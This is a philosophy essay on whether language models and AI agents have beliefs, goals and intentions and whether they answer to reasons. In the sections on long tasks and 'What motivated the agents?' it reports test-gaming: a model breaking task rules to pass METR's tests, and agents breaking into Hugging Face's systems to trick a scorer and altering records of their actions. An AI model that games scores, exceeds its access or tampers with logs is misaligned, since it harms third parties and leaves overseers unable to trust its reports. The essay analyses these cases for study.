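The AI systems philosophers now discuss most are language models, programs that predict text. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers and updates these lists through many layers, so that each list reflects the words before it. The numbers it computes in these layers are its *activations*. It then calculates how probable each next word is, adds one of the likelier words to the text, and repeats the process. During training, an automatic procedure compares its predictions with real text and adjusts its *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how it calculates. Developers usually train it further on ratings of its answers. An *agent* is a language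 model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so that its text can trigger actions.

### Why the training objective doesn't settle the goal

We can infer little about a system's own goals from its designer's purpose. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams that create the same language model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat with people. The two copies would do the same thing when given the same text.

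The training objective is more closely connected with how a system works, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet the woman on her way to the shop wants bread. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) in which a model learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the model memorised the sums it had seen and got most new ones wrong. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it had acquired a general method, which treats numbers as positions on a circle, and it could do new sums too. The same training objective produced both of these quite different ways of working.

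Something similar could happen with goals. If people reward a model for accurate answers, it might do well because it aims at accuracy, because it aims at their approval, or because it has many habits and no aim at all. People can't tell these apart from the score as long as they lead to the same answers.

Teleosemanticists will reply that a system's training history still matters. But a heart has the function of pumping without wanting to pump. Similarly, if training selected a state because it raised a score, it doesn't follow that the system wants a high score.

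### Reading the board

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions on representation from Dretske, Fodor, Millikan and others, and argue that language models meet all five. Their main example is a 2023 experiment on Othello, a game in which two players put black and white discs on a 64-square board. Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board.

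One condition is that a system's inner states carry information about the world. To test this, the researchers used *probes*, small separate programs trained to predict some fact from the model's activations alone. The probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This does not meet Dretske's own definition, which requires certainty, but some later theorists require only that a state make something more probable.

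A successful probe doesn't show which description of the board the model uses. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the results are very different if researchers classify the squares by whose turn it is instead of by colour. This problem resembles the disagreement about whether the frog's state means *fly* or *small, dark, moving thing*. Here, though, researchers can compare how well each description works.

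A powerful enough probe might also succeed when the activations merely record the list of moves, by learning the rules and working out the board itself. Fodor's condition that representations must *cause* what a system does is useful here. The researchers altered the activations so that, according to the probe, a square had changed, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The model was evidently using the states that the probes had found.

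Fodor also required that representations affect one another in ways that resemble reasoning. The evidence on this condition is more mixed than on the first two. Li and colleagues left out all the games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves, and the model did as well on those games as on the rest, so it hadn't just memorised games. But other researchers found that the model relies partly on thousands of narrow rules, and language models that had learned sentences of the form "A is B" could fail with "B is A". If a person believed that the baker is Anna but had no idea who Anna is, that would be at best a strange sort of belief.

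According to structural theories, relations among representations should mirror relations among the things they represent, as on a map. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, examples that matched the names of reddish colours with the numerical codes computers use for them. GPT-3 could then match the names of blues with their codes, which suggests that it already had something like a map of how colours are related.

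The last condition comes from teleosemantics. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection because it keeps the weights that reduce errors. They think it makes no difference that mutations are random while the adjustments in training are not, and they seem right.

It is harder to say what the states mean on this theory. In Othello, the model predicts legal moves successfully because its states correspond to the board, so Millikan could say that they represent the board. But a prediction of the next word in an article on cats succeeds if it matches what people write about cats, whether or not that is true. Perhaps the model's state means only that people *say* that cats purr. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar objection by arguing that representing the world is an efficient way to predict text. This is plausible where most of what people write is accurate,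 but it doesn't help with popular misconceptions, where a model that represented the truth would predict the text less well.

### Are the models disposed to act?

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is a strong case that language models have representations, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. On nearly every theory, beliefs and desires also dispose whoever has them to act. The woman's belief that the shop is open would hardly count as a belief if it had no tendency to affect where she went.

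They consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as a variety of means to one end. They suggest two replies:

- Each conversation might involve a different agent. The one that plays chess with you on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote for you on Monday.
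- A model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes.

The first reply seems better. It implies that the model's beliefs are short-lived, but a person who lost her memory every evening could still believe things during the day. The second reply needs support from evidence other than the model's answers. Almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone, and if we can always say that the model is lying, no inconsistency would ever count against its having beliefs.

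Grace Helton has argued that people believe something only if they could give it up when faced with strong evidence against it. This seems to be a problem for the claim that a model has beliefs if its weights no longer change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models adjust to what they read within a conversation, for example when someone corrects them. If this is right, it also favours the view that a model's beliefs belong to a conversation.

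The case is stronger for agents that carry out long tasks than for chatbots. These agents divide a job into parts, write a plan, follow it, and try something else when a step fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what they intend. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: users set the agents' goals, agents often begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, and their behaviour comes from a mixture of training, standing instructions and user requests with no clear order of priority.

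The tasks have since become longer. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks in mid-2026. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 11.3 hours. The model often broke the rules, and this estimate counted those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

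For the question about goals, the gap between the two numbers matters more than either number. METR's designers wanted to know whether the model could do the tasks, but it was far better at obtaining passing scores than at doing them. This suggests that some of its attempts were aimed at the score rather than the task, though a habit of using whatever works would produce much the same results.

Long tasks therefore weaken the first complication, since agents that break the rules aren't simply adopting their users' goals. They also show that an agent can keep working towards one result for many hours. But they provide little evidence about stability in Goldstein and Levinstein's sense. To test that, researchers would have to word the same task in many different ways and see whether the agent still pursued the same ends.

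### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald approach belief and intention through what language models write. Some people compare a language model to a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own. On this view, the model's words have meaning only because people's words do. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this comparison. If a program replaced the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato", the new sentence would be false but meaningful, even if nobody had ever written it, because its words and grammar come from people. Much of what language models write could get its meaning in a similar way.

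New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for them, and list some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had ever used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. The model can't have copied these names from people who already used them for those parts, because the picture is new.

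People might still have supplied the meaning in some other way, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rated the model's answers may have given its words a meaning. But models without that training produce text that seems just as meaningful.
- The model's creators may have intended its output to mean something. But then identical models would differ in meaning if one team wanted a chatbot and the other a measuring instrument.
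- The user may have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a machine had generated the prompt at random.
- Readers may give the name its meaning by interpreting it. But if a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and came only before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

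On a standard theory, introducing a new name requires an intention to use it for something. If GPT-4 intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, that intention would explain why the name refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names like this one are *some* evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

A defender of the library view could instead reply that "Marion Starlight" is short for "the revolutionary who served on the Committee of Public Safety" and so on, and that those words get their meaning from people. Lederman and Mahowald could ask what makes the name short for that description if nobody intended it to be. One could also deny that the name refers to anyone until a reader adopts it. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with denying reference in these cases, though it means rejecting what seems obvious to most people who read the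 text.

They also base their case for interpretationism on what makes an explanation good. They say an explanation is good if it is accurate, covers many circumstances, and is easy to use. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It will say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle derive these answers from the model's weights, but it is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a history professor. If it then invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another, this explanation would fail, and if the same happened on every subject, interpretationists would say the model had no beliefs. So on their view a model needs some consistency to have beliefs, but it doesn't have to be consistent about everything.

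### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think the case for beliefs and goals is stronger for agents. They discuss Smallville, a simulated town where a language model runs the characters. The program records each character's observations as sentences in a file. The model picks out the important ones, draws general conclusions and writes a plan for the next day. One character's file said that she wanted to plan a Valentine's Day party. She invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do, and changed her plans to suit them.

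It would be hard to find anything other than the party that connects all those conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that interpretationists should say the character wanted to hold the party, and so should people who think that wanting something is just being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

The characters have something like Fodor's inner sentences, since the program stores sentences in their files. But writing "You want to hold a party" in a file doesn't by itself create a desire, any more than writing it in a diary would. The program also has to use the sentence to decide what the character does next. The party is a fairly good example of this, though it took place in a small world where everything happens through descriptions in words.

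According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Eric Schwitzgebel holds that someone who believes something tends to act in certain ways, draw certain conclusions, and have certain conscious experiences. Someone who believes a shop is open, for example, tends to feel surprised on finding the door locked. A system with only some of these tendencies is a borderline case of a believer. If the characters in Smallville have no experiences, then on this view it would be neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they believe things. That seems a sensible answer for a simple program in an artificial town, but many philosophers would deny that belief has any necessary connection with consciousness.

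In "Turing's Test", Davidson argued that typed conversation can't by itself show that a machine means anything by its words, because the questioner, unlike a radical interpreter, can't see how the words relate to the world. An agent that works on files and programs comes closer to meeting this demand than a chatbot does, because an interpreter can compare what it writes about a file with what the file contains. Davidson also thought that a believer must have the idea of being mistaken, and the length of a task alone can't establish that an agent has this idea.

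### Looking inside or watching what it does

An interpreter of people has to rely mostly on behaviour, but researchers can record every activation in an AI system. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) hopes that this access will let them read the system's beliefs and goals directly. The long-term aim of his programme, *propositional interpretability*, is "thought logging", a running record of the system's most important beliefs, goals and probabilities.

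Chalmers explains why knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to tell what it believes or aims at. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole content leaves open the system's attitude to it. A system that represents that a bank often refuses loans to members of some group may believe that this happens or aim to make it happen.

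He starts from Lewis's question of how we could work out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings if we knew all the physical facts about him. Davidson had asked a similar question but allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. Lewis's interpreter could distinguish a thinker from Block's machine with its stored conversations, because she could examine its internal workings.

Chalmers avoids arguments about whether AI systems have minds by speaking of *generalised* attitudes. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Speaking this way is useful for engineers who want to know a system's goals. It also means that a complete log of a system's generalised attitudes wouldn't show that it has beliefs in the sense that the woman does.

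Friedman and Duede think that researchers should begin with behaviour. Their discussion of belief uses four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 for deciding whether a model's inner states are beliefs:

- *Accuracy*: the states should generally be true, and their truth should explain the system's success.
- *Coherence*: they should fit together logically.
- *Uniformity*: states of the same kind should occur across different subjects.
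- *Use*: the system should normally use them in producing what it says and does.

Experiments have produced mixed results on these standards. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such a probe could fail on statements containing "not", so it had probably learned to detect something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark (2024) had more success with larger models, finding a pattern in the activations that separated true from false statements across several datasets. By changing this pattern, they could make a model treat a true statement as false. Bürger and colleagues found two such patterns, only one of which applies in the same way to positive and negative statements. Friedman and Duede see no consensus in these results, and Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence on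 use is especially unclear.

Friedman and Duede's main objection would apply even to a perfect probe. Suppose the woman believes the shop will be open on Monday, but buys bread on Saturday because she has guests coming and can't risk being wrong. Michael Bratman would say that, in planning her shopping, she *accepts* that the shop will be shut, although she doesn't believe it. What people accept depends on the stakes as well as the evidence, whereas the stakes don't affect what they believe. If a probe found "The shop will be shut" among the states guiding a model's behaviour, we still wouldn't know whether the model believed it or only accepted it. To find out, we would have to see what happened when we changed the stakes but kept the evidence the same.

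They propose to study models under many conditions. Researchers could vary a model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of an earlier conversation it can access. This also seems the right way to test for instability. If a model gives the same answer under all these conditions, that answer is a much better candidate for a belief.

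Friedman and Duede recognise that behaviour can also mislead, because a system may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. Watching it more won't solve this problem, but its activations might show whether it was responding to the request or to signs of a test. Friedman and Duede don't oppose examining a system's internals, and Lewis's version of interpretation includes behaviour among the physical facts, so the disagreement is mostly about where to begin. Friedman and Duede make a good case for beginning with behaviour when distinguishing belief from acceptance.

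### A rhyme in advance

The evidence about intentions is similar. Researchers at Anthropic traced the activations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming verse. They found that states for a possible rhyming word became active before the model began the line that would end with it, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme.

Friedman and Duede discuss the philosopher Williams, who compared such states with Bratman's account of intention. Like intentions, the states can concern something that comes later, in this case later in the text, and they guide what the model writes. But someone who intends to do something has settled the matter, at least for now, and these states are less settled. If the model is heading for "hat", the alternative "cat" still influences how it writes the line. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they differ from ours. Friedman and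 Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind, and may carry out Plan A in a way that keeps Plan B open. The woman, for example, might walk to the shop by the road that passes the supermarket. To decide between these interpretations, we would need to see what the model does when its first plan fails, and a single couplet is too short to show that.

Economic games provide longer tests. Mei and colleagues (2024) had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it asked for less as responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can plan with other players in mind. It might equally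 show that the models' preferences depend on what they have just been doing. People may also be more generous after playing the other role, so such a change doesn't show that a player has no preferences.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière doubts that training gives models lasting values. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, he argues that current methods produce only shallow tendencies that depend on a request's wording. If he is right, a model that refuses to help with a burglary may have nothing like a settled objection to theft. Experiments can test this, because he would be wrong about a model that kept refusing however people asked and whatever else it was doing.

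### What motivated the agents?

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the tasks. It also says that the agents falsely believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

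In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the investigators looked for the agents' reasons in the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. The most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining passwords or equipment that the agents could share.

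On Dennett's account, METR's statement is true if it makes better sense of what the agents did than rival explanations do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which appeared before METR's findings, gives an obvious rival explanation, that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. But METR found that many of them were already very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one to steal.

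The false belief explains even more. The agents could have got perfect marks by handing in the answers they already had, but they spent days looking for ways to make those answers seem legitimate. We could have predicted this from what METR says they wanted and believed, but not from what would actually have raised their scores, much as the woman's false belief explains why she walked to a shop that was shut. Lederman and Mahowald's tests also support the ascription, because it is accurate, easy to use and explains many different actions.

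Fodor would also require inner states that represent the scorer and cause the agents to act as they did. The agents' written reasoning may be evidence of such states, but Friedman and Duede note that models' reports about how they reached an answer are often misleading. METR found that agents that focused heavily on altering the record of their actions didn't seem to try to alter their reasoning, so they probably weren't writing it to impress the scorer. A better test would be to change the relevant activations and see whether the agents still focused on Hugging Face. METR couldn't do this, or even question the main model involved.

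Teleosemanticists would need to know how the models were trained. If training had favoured certain states because they helped models work out how they would be graded, those states could represent the scorer, and could misrepresent it here. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a proper inquiry into an agent's "motives" would let outside experts run the models and examine the training data.

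Davidson would look for a shared world and some grasp of error. The agents exchanged messages about the same programs and files, and some posted corrections when their own earlier messages had misled others. The check they were worried about didn't exist, so none of them had observed it, but they had read a paper that led them to expect it. People acquire many of their false beliefs this way. Davidson would still ask whether the agents understood that they might be mistaken or only produced the words that usually follow a mistake.

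METR's statement about the group would be true if most of the roughly 700 agents had this motive, so it doesn't require a group mind. The agents could have had other motives too, and METR also attributes to them a general inclination to help their "peers". The motive doesn't have to belong to the underlying model. METR didn't study how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances, so its evidence concerns what they wanted during those runs.

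The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it. In The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says the agents' own reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he calls "very credulous". The counts of the agents' stated reasons therefore deserve less weight. This matters less for the false belief, because the days of unnecessary work are evidence of it regardless of what the agents wrote.

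## Do AI systems answer to reasons?

METR could explain what the agents did by what they wanted and falsely believed. For Robert Brandom, a believer must also be answerable for its beliefs. The woman was answerable for her false belief about the shop, since her neighbour could ask why she held it and criticise her for ignoring the notice. Philosophers who use Brandom's ideas disagree about whether an AI system can be answerable in this way.

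### Brandom on building a speaker

Brandom discussed artificial intelligence in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), long before today's language models. As he explained to Marshall, in *Between Saying and Doing*, an interview named after the book, the classical AI project required programmers to write down as explicit rules everything that people know how to do. Brandom proposed a different project, which is to find a set of abilities that meets two conditions:

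- Systems that don't use language can have each of these abilities.
- An algorithm can combine them into the ability to use a language.

The algorithm may only do simple things, such as going to the next instruction on a list or choosing an instruction by a yes-or-no test. Someone who can multiply and subtract can do long division by combining these abilities in this way.

Brandom doubted that anyone could build up language like this. His argument in the book is about revising beliefs. When the woman learns that the shop is shut, she should stop believing that she can buy bread there, but she shouldn't change her mind about the baker's name. The news also changes endlessly many other facts. For example, the shop is now a shut shop in the same street as a man with a cold. She has to ignore nearly all such facts, though any of them could turn out to matter (the man with the cold might be the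 baker). Brandom thought only a language user can pick out facts like these, and so only a language user can ignore the right ones. If so, no algorithm can assemble this ability from abilities that don't involve language.

Language models are counterexamples to this argument if they revise beliefs, because running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding, which a pocket calculator can do, and an algorithm combines the steps. Brandom could answer that training produced this combination and nobody designed it. In the book, he treats training as a separate way of extending abilities. This answer would support a claim about how people could *design* a speaker, but not the claim that no algorithm could *be* one. To defend the second claim, he would have to deny that models have beliefs to revise, and his reason would have to concern norms rather than algorithms.

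His account of norms doesn't exclude machines from the start. He told Marshall that thinkers differ from clever predators because they are open to a special kind of appraisal, of whether they have reasons for what they think and do, and not because they have "some distinctive Cartesian mental substance". He also recommended scorekeeping to AI researchers and said that one version of the computer game *The Sims* already used it. But a game character can store a list of everyone's commitments without being committed to anything itself.

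### Players or suppliers of moves?

*There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) makes the most direct case for including AI systems. It argues from Brandom's theory that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons if it can give reasons and ask for them, as Brandom's players do. On this view, the complexity of neural networks is no obstacle. That seems right, since nobody could follow what the woman's neurons are doing either, and her neighbour still asks her why she thinks the shop is open.

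But a system might make all the right moves without playing. As Sambrotta (2026) reports in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, the article under discussion argues that language models do exactly this. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To understand a claim is to be able to follow the norms for what it implies and what it rules out.
2. Following a norm is more than behaving in a way that fits it.
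3. Training gives models only statistical patterns in which words occur together.
4. So what models write may fit the norms, but they don't follow them.

The article concludes that a chatbot that offers reasons and takes back claims is simulating assertion. The chatbot isn't asserting things on someone else's behalf, because usually no identifiable person stands behind the content. It also isn't like a small child who has partly learned to assert things, because it has learned a different kind of pattern.

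Step 3 is weaker than it looks. A neuroscientist who examined the woman's brain would find patterns of firing, not norms. In an earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) follows Wittgenstein in holding that nothing inside a speaker, whether an image or a calculation, makes it the case that she is following a rule. If that is true, the statistics inside a model can't show whether it is following rules, so the argument has to depend on the model's place in a practice.

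Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes that place decisive. Models supply candidate moves, and people determine what standing the moves have. Fenoglio lists three conditions that make the exchange one-sided:

- Only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness.
- Only people are accountable for what follows from it.
- An output has no standing until people take it up, even if only to reject it.

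Fenoglio thinks these conditions hold however capable a model becomes, and that no test of its behaviour could show otherwise. Fenoglio's reason is that being committed to a claim means occupying a position, rather than having a capability, and that in this position others can challenge you, penalise you and withdraw your entitlements.

The third condition is hard to reconcile with how groups of agents behave. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents read and corrected one another's messages before any person had seen them. Fenoglio discusses a milder case, an experiment in which interacting models settled on shared conventions, and argues that these conventions are only stable patterns until people adopt them as norms. Fenoglio thus assumes that only people can give a move its standing, which Marchettoni disputes.

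Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the required kind of position. If they could, the asymmetry depends on how people have arranged things so far. Better technology alone might still not remove it, but Fenoglio would be wrong to place the conditions "irreducibly" on the human side.

### Testimony without responsibility

If models can't answer for what they tell us, it is unclear why we should believe them. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom's account of assertion to argue, roughly, as follows:

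1. To assert something is an action, and whoever does it is responsible for the quality of the claim.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything or give testimony.
4. So what a machine produces can justify a belief only if some person vouches for it.

Sparrow and Flenady illustrate the connection between words and actions with an example from Brandom. A two-year-old walks confidently into a room and says that the house is on fire, but she isn't about to grab her favourite toy and run, so she doesn't really mean it. In the same way, they say, ChatGPT may report that red things are coloured, but it can't stop at a red light. Engineers can build AI systems that do, such as driverless cars, so the argument depends on step 2.

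They defend step 2 by arguing that we can hold someone responsible only if we can conceive of her feeling remorse. We tell remorse from mere annoyance by faces and voices, so we couldn't draw the distinction in something that looks like a filing cabinet. They accept that this defence is controversial and say that any other reason for denying moral agency to machines would work as well.

Someone may have to defend what they say even if they can't be blamed for harm. We hold a five-year-old morally responsible for very little, but if she says that it is raining, we can ask how she knows, and she can look out of the window again. Similarly, if someone denies that machines are moral agents because they can't suffer, it doesn't follow that we can't ask machines for reasons. Sparrow and Flenady also need the claim that a demand for reasons has force only for someone we could blame.

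Step 4 also seems too strong. Sparrow and Flenady write that without a person's backing a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless". But Brandom allows that if a parrot reliably squawks "red" when it sees red things, we can infer from a squawk that something red is there. Footprints are also evidence, though nobody vouches for them. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that someone still has to judge that the squawks are reliable, and is responsible for that judgement.

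According to the reply, someone who relies on testimony can pass responsibility for the claim to the person who gave it. If the woman tells a friend that the shop is open and cites her neighbour, the friend can take the matter up with the neighbour. If she relied on a machine, she can explain her mistake by saying "the machine said so", but she can't pass on the responsibility. According to Sparrow and Flenady, the community decides who can vouch for a machine, perhaps someone with a record of sound judgement, and it can later change its mind, much as judges can depart from precedent.

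### A claim withdrawn

Suppose the woman asks a language model on the holiday Monday whether the shop is open. The model answers that it is, because it opens at eight on Mondays. She tells it about the notice in the window, and it replies that it was wrong and that the shop is shut. The postman is keeping score again, and there is a good deal he can record without deciding whether the model has a mind:

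- The model put forward the claim that the shop is open, which implies that customers can get in.
- It gave the usual hours as a reason.
- The claim is incompatible with what the notice says.
- The model took the claim back after she mentioned the notice.
- When she then asked where to buy bread, it suggested the supermarket, so it had dropped the implications of the claim too.

The woman's own score looked much the same when her neighbour corrected her. The two sides would disagree about other matters:

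- Did the model commit itself to anything, or did it only produce a sentence that she treated as a move?
- Did it give way because the notice was good evidence, or because she objected?
- Does the withdrawal bind it? An hour later it may tell her neighbour, in a new conversation, that the shop is open.
- Who bears the cost of the error? The woman may waste a walk and the company may lose a customer, but it isn't clear that the model loses anything.

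Researchers can test why the model gave way by objecting for a bad reason, for example that a horoscope advises against shopping. A model that withdraws its claim as readily for the horoscope as for the notice is responding to disapproval, not evidence. Some people do this too. Better training might reduce this fault, so it doesn't seem to rule out in principle that models can answer to reasons.

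Whether the withdrawal binds the model depends partly on who the speaker is. If each conversation involves a different agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggested, the agent that talks to the neighbour never withdrew anything. If the speaker is the model itself, it has gone back on its word. Engineers could store withdrawals and have the model check them in later conversations. But the woman's withdrawal binds her even if she forgets it, because her neighbour can remind her and ask for an explanation. For a model to be bound in that sense, people would have to adopt social conventions for holding its record against it and for deciding when a copied or retrained model still counts as the same speaker.

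The consequences of error are also largely set by social institutions. A law could suspend an unreliable system from giving advice, or require compensation from a fund set aside for its mistakes. Companies can owe money and break contracts, although no company has feelings of its own. The comparison is limited, because when a company pays damages, its owners and staff lose something.

One gap looks more like a matter of principle. Sparrow and Flenady explain that Brandom's later work makes normative statuses depend on *mutual* recognition. I can't become a good chess player just by thinking I am one. Others have to recognise me as one, and I have to recognise them as competent to judge. So people would have to treat a model as answerable, and the model would have to treat them as entitled to correct it. A model that changes its answer when corrected does something similar, but critics will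 say it is only simulating recognition.

No law or memory system would settle whether a model answers to reasons or only simulates doing so, but Marchettoni's position suggests a reply. Suppose a model withdrew claims only when given good objections, stood by those withdrawals, and changed its behaviour when people penalised it. Anyone who still said it was only simulating would have to explain what more the woman does when she accepts her neighbour's correction. Brandom's account offers no obvious answer, since it explains commitments by what people do and how they treat one another, not by anything hidden inside them.

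### Is training an upbringing?

One possible answer is that the woman was brought up to respond to reasons. John McDowell's claims about second nature concern people and animals, so applying them to language models is an inference.

Upbringing involves correction, and so does training. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe a common method. People compare answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, then learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

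−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

Here *r* is the score, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. If both answers score the same, the quantity is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more, it falls to about 0.13. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

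The formula includes which answer a rater preferred, but not why. The numbers are the same whether the rater liked the answer because it was true or because it was polite. A parent can tell a child, "You don't know it's open, because you haven't looked." According to Sambrotta's commentary, correcting a child this way treats her as having committed herself to something, which helps to constitute the norms she is learning. Training only calibrates a system to match patterns. Arai and Tsugawa think that people's ratings do bring in norms, and propose that for language models truth is a kind of consensus. But if the shop was closed on the holiday and all the raters thought it was open, they would all be wrong.

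Besides ratings, a model's training includes an enormous amount of text in which people give reasons and criticise them. The model arguably receives the product of many upbringings without having had one itself, but it is not clear that this lack matters. A woman who lost all memory of her childhood could still see that the notice counted against her belief, so the ability seems to matter more than its history. McDowell could probably accept this, because he appeals to upbringing to show that responding to reasons isn't supernatural, and neither is training. He would have a better objection in the idea that upbringing transforms an animal that already perceives and wants things, since a language model did neither before its training began.

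Sambrotta (2023) raises a different difficulty: we teach people rules partly by praise and blame, but praising or blaming a machine has no effect because it can't appreciate being rewarded or punished. Sambrotta concludes that today's systems aren't responsible agents, but that future ones might be. However, some sanctions work without hurting anyone. If a shop assistant keeps getting the opening hours wrong, people stop asking him, and a model can lose its credibility in the same way. The critic will reply that the shop assistant minds this, or at least could, while the model can't.

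Akeel Bilgrami contrasts intending with predicting. Language models work by predicting words, but concluding that his contrast excludes them is again an inference, and a hasty one. When a model calculates how probable the next word is, it is carrying out a step in producing the text, not forecasting its own behavior from evidence of its habits. If an agent writes that it will check a file, we can ask why, and it can usually give reasons. This leaves open the question we started with, whether those reasons are really its own.

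### Does anything matter to a model?

Hans Jonas would say that nothing matters to a torpedo, because it needs nothing. The organisational approach suggests that nothing matters to today's language models either, though its defenders developed it for organisms. People supply the electricity and replace broken parts; a model's weights don't repair themselves or keep the servers running. A candle flame is closer to a cell in this respect than a model is, because the flame's heat melts the wax that feeds it.

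Sambrotta's commentary connects this with Brandom's distinction between *sentience*, the awareness that animals have as they pursue what they need, and *sapience*, the ability to use concepts. Many philosophers think that sapience requires sentience. Others, including Ryan Simonelli, whom Sambrotta cites, argue that sapience is possible without it. Sambrotta thinks that models lack both sentience and any normative status.

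If Jonas is right, nothing is good or bad for a language model in the way that a fly is good for a frog. But a speaker can be answerable for a claim without having a stake in it. A bored clerk who says that the office opens at nine has committed himself to that claim even if he doesn't care whether it is true. A follower of Jonas can reply that the clerk cares about something, such as his job, and that this lets other people put pressure on him. That reply explains how we get people to honour their commitments, but it is less convincing as an account of what it is to have a commitment.

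Giving a machine needs wouldn't be enough to make it answer to reasons either. An agent that earned money and used it to pay for its own servers would come closer to maintaining itself, but that wouldn't show that it could tell a good reason from a bad one. McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason, and such a wolf could still ask why he should do what keeps him alive.

### The argument from missing intentions

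Anandi Hattiangadi denies that meaning is normative, but she doubts on other grounds that language models say anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues from the premises that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

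They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally assumes that she means a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant. Similarly, if someone says, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," only the speaker's intention determines whom "she" and "her" refer to.

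Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the problem extends beyond ambiguous words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages. If Sita says that there is something in the boot, she may be speaking British English and mean part of a car, or speaking Canadian English and mean footwear. Her intention determines which conventions apply, although she can't make a word mean whatever she likes. Without such an intention, they argue, nothing connects a model's output with one language rather than another.

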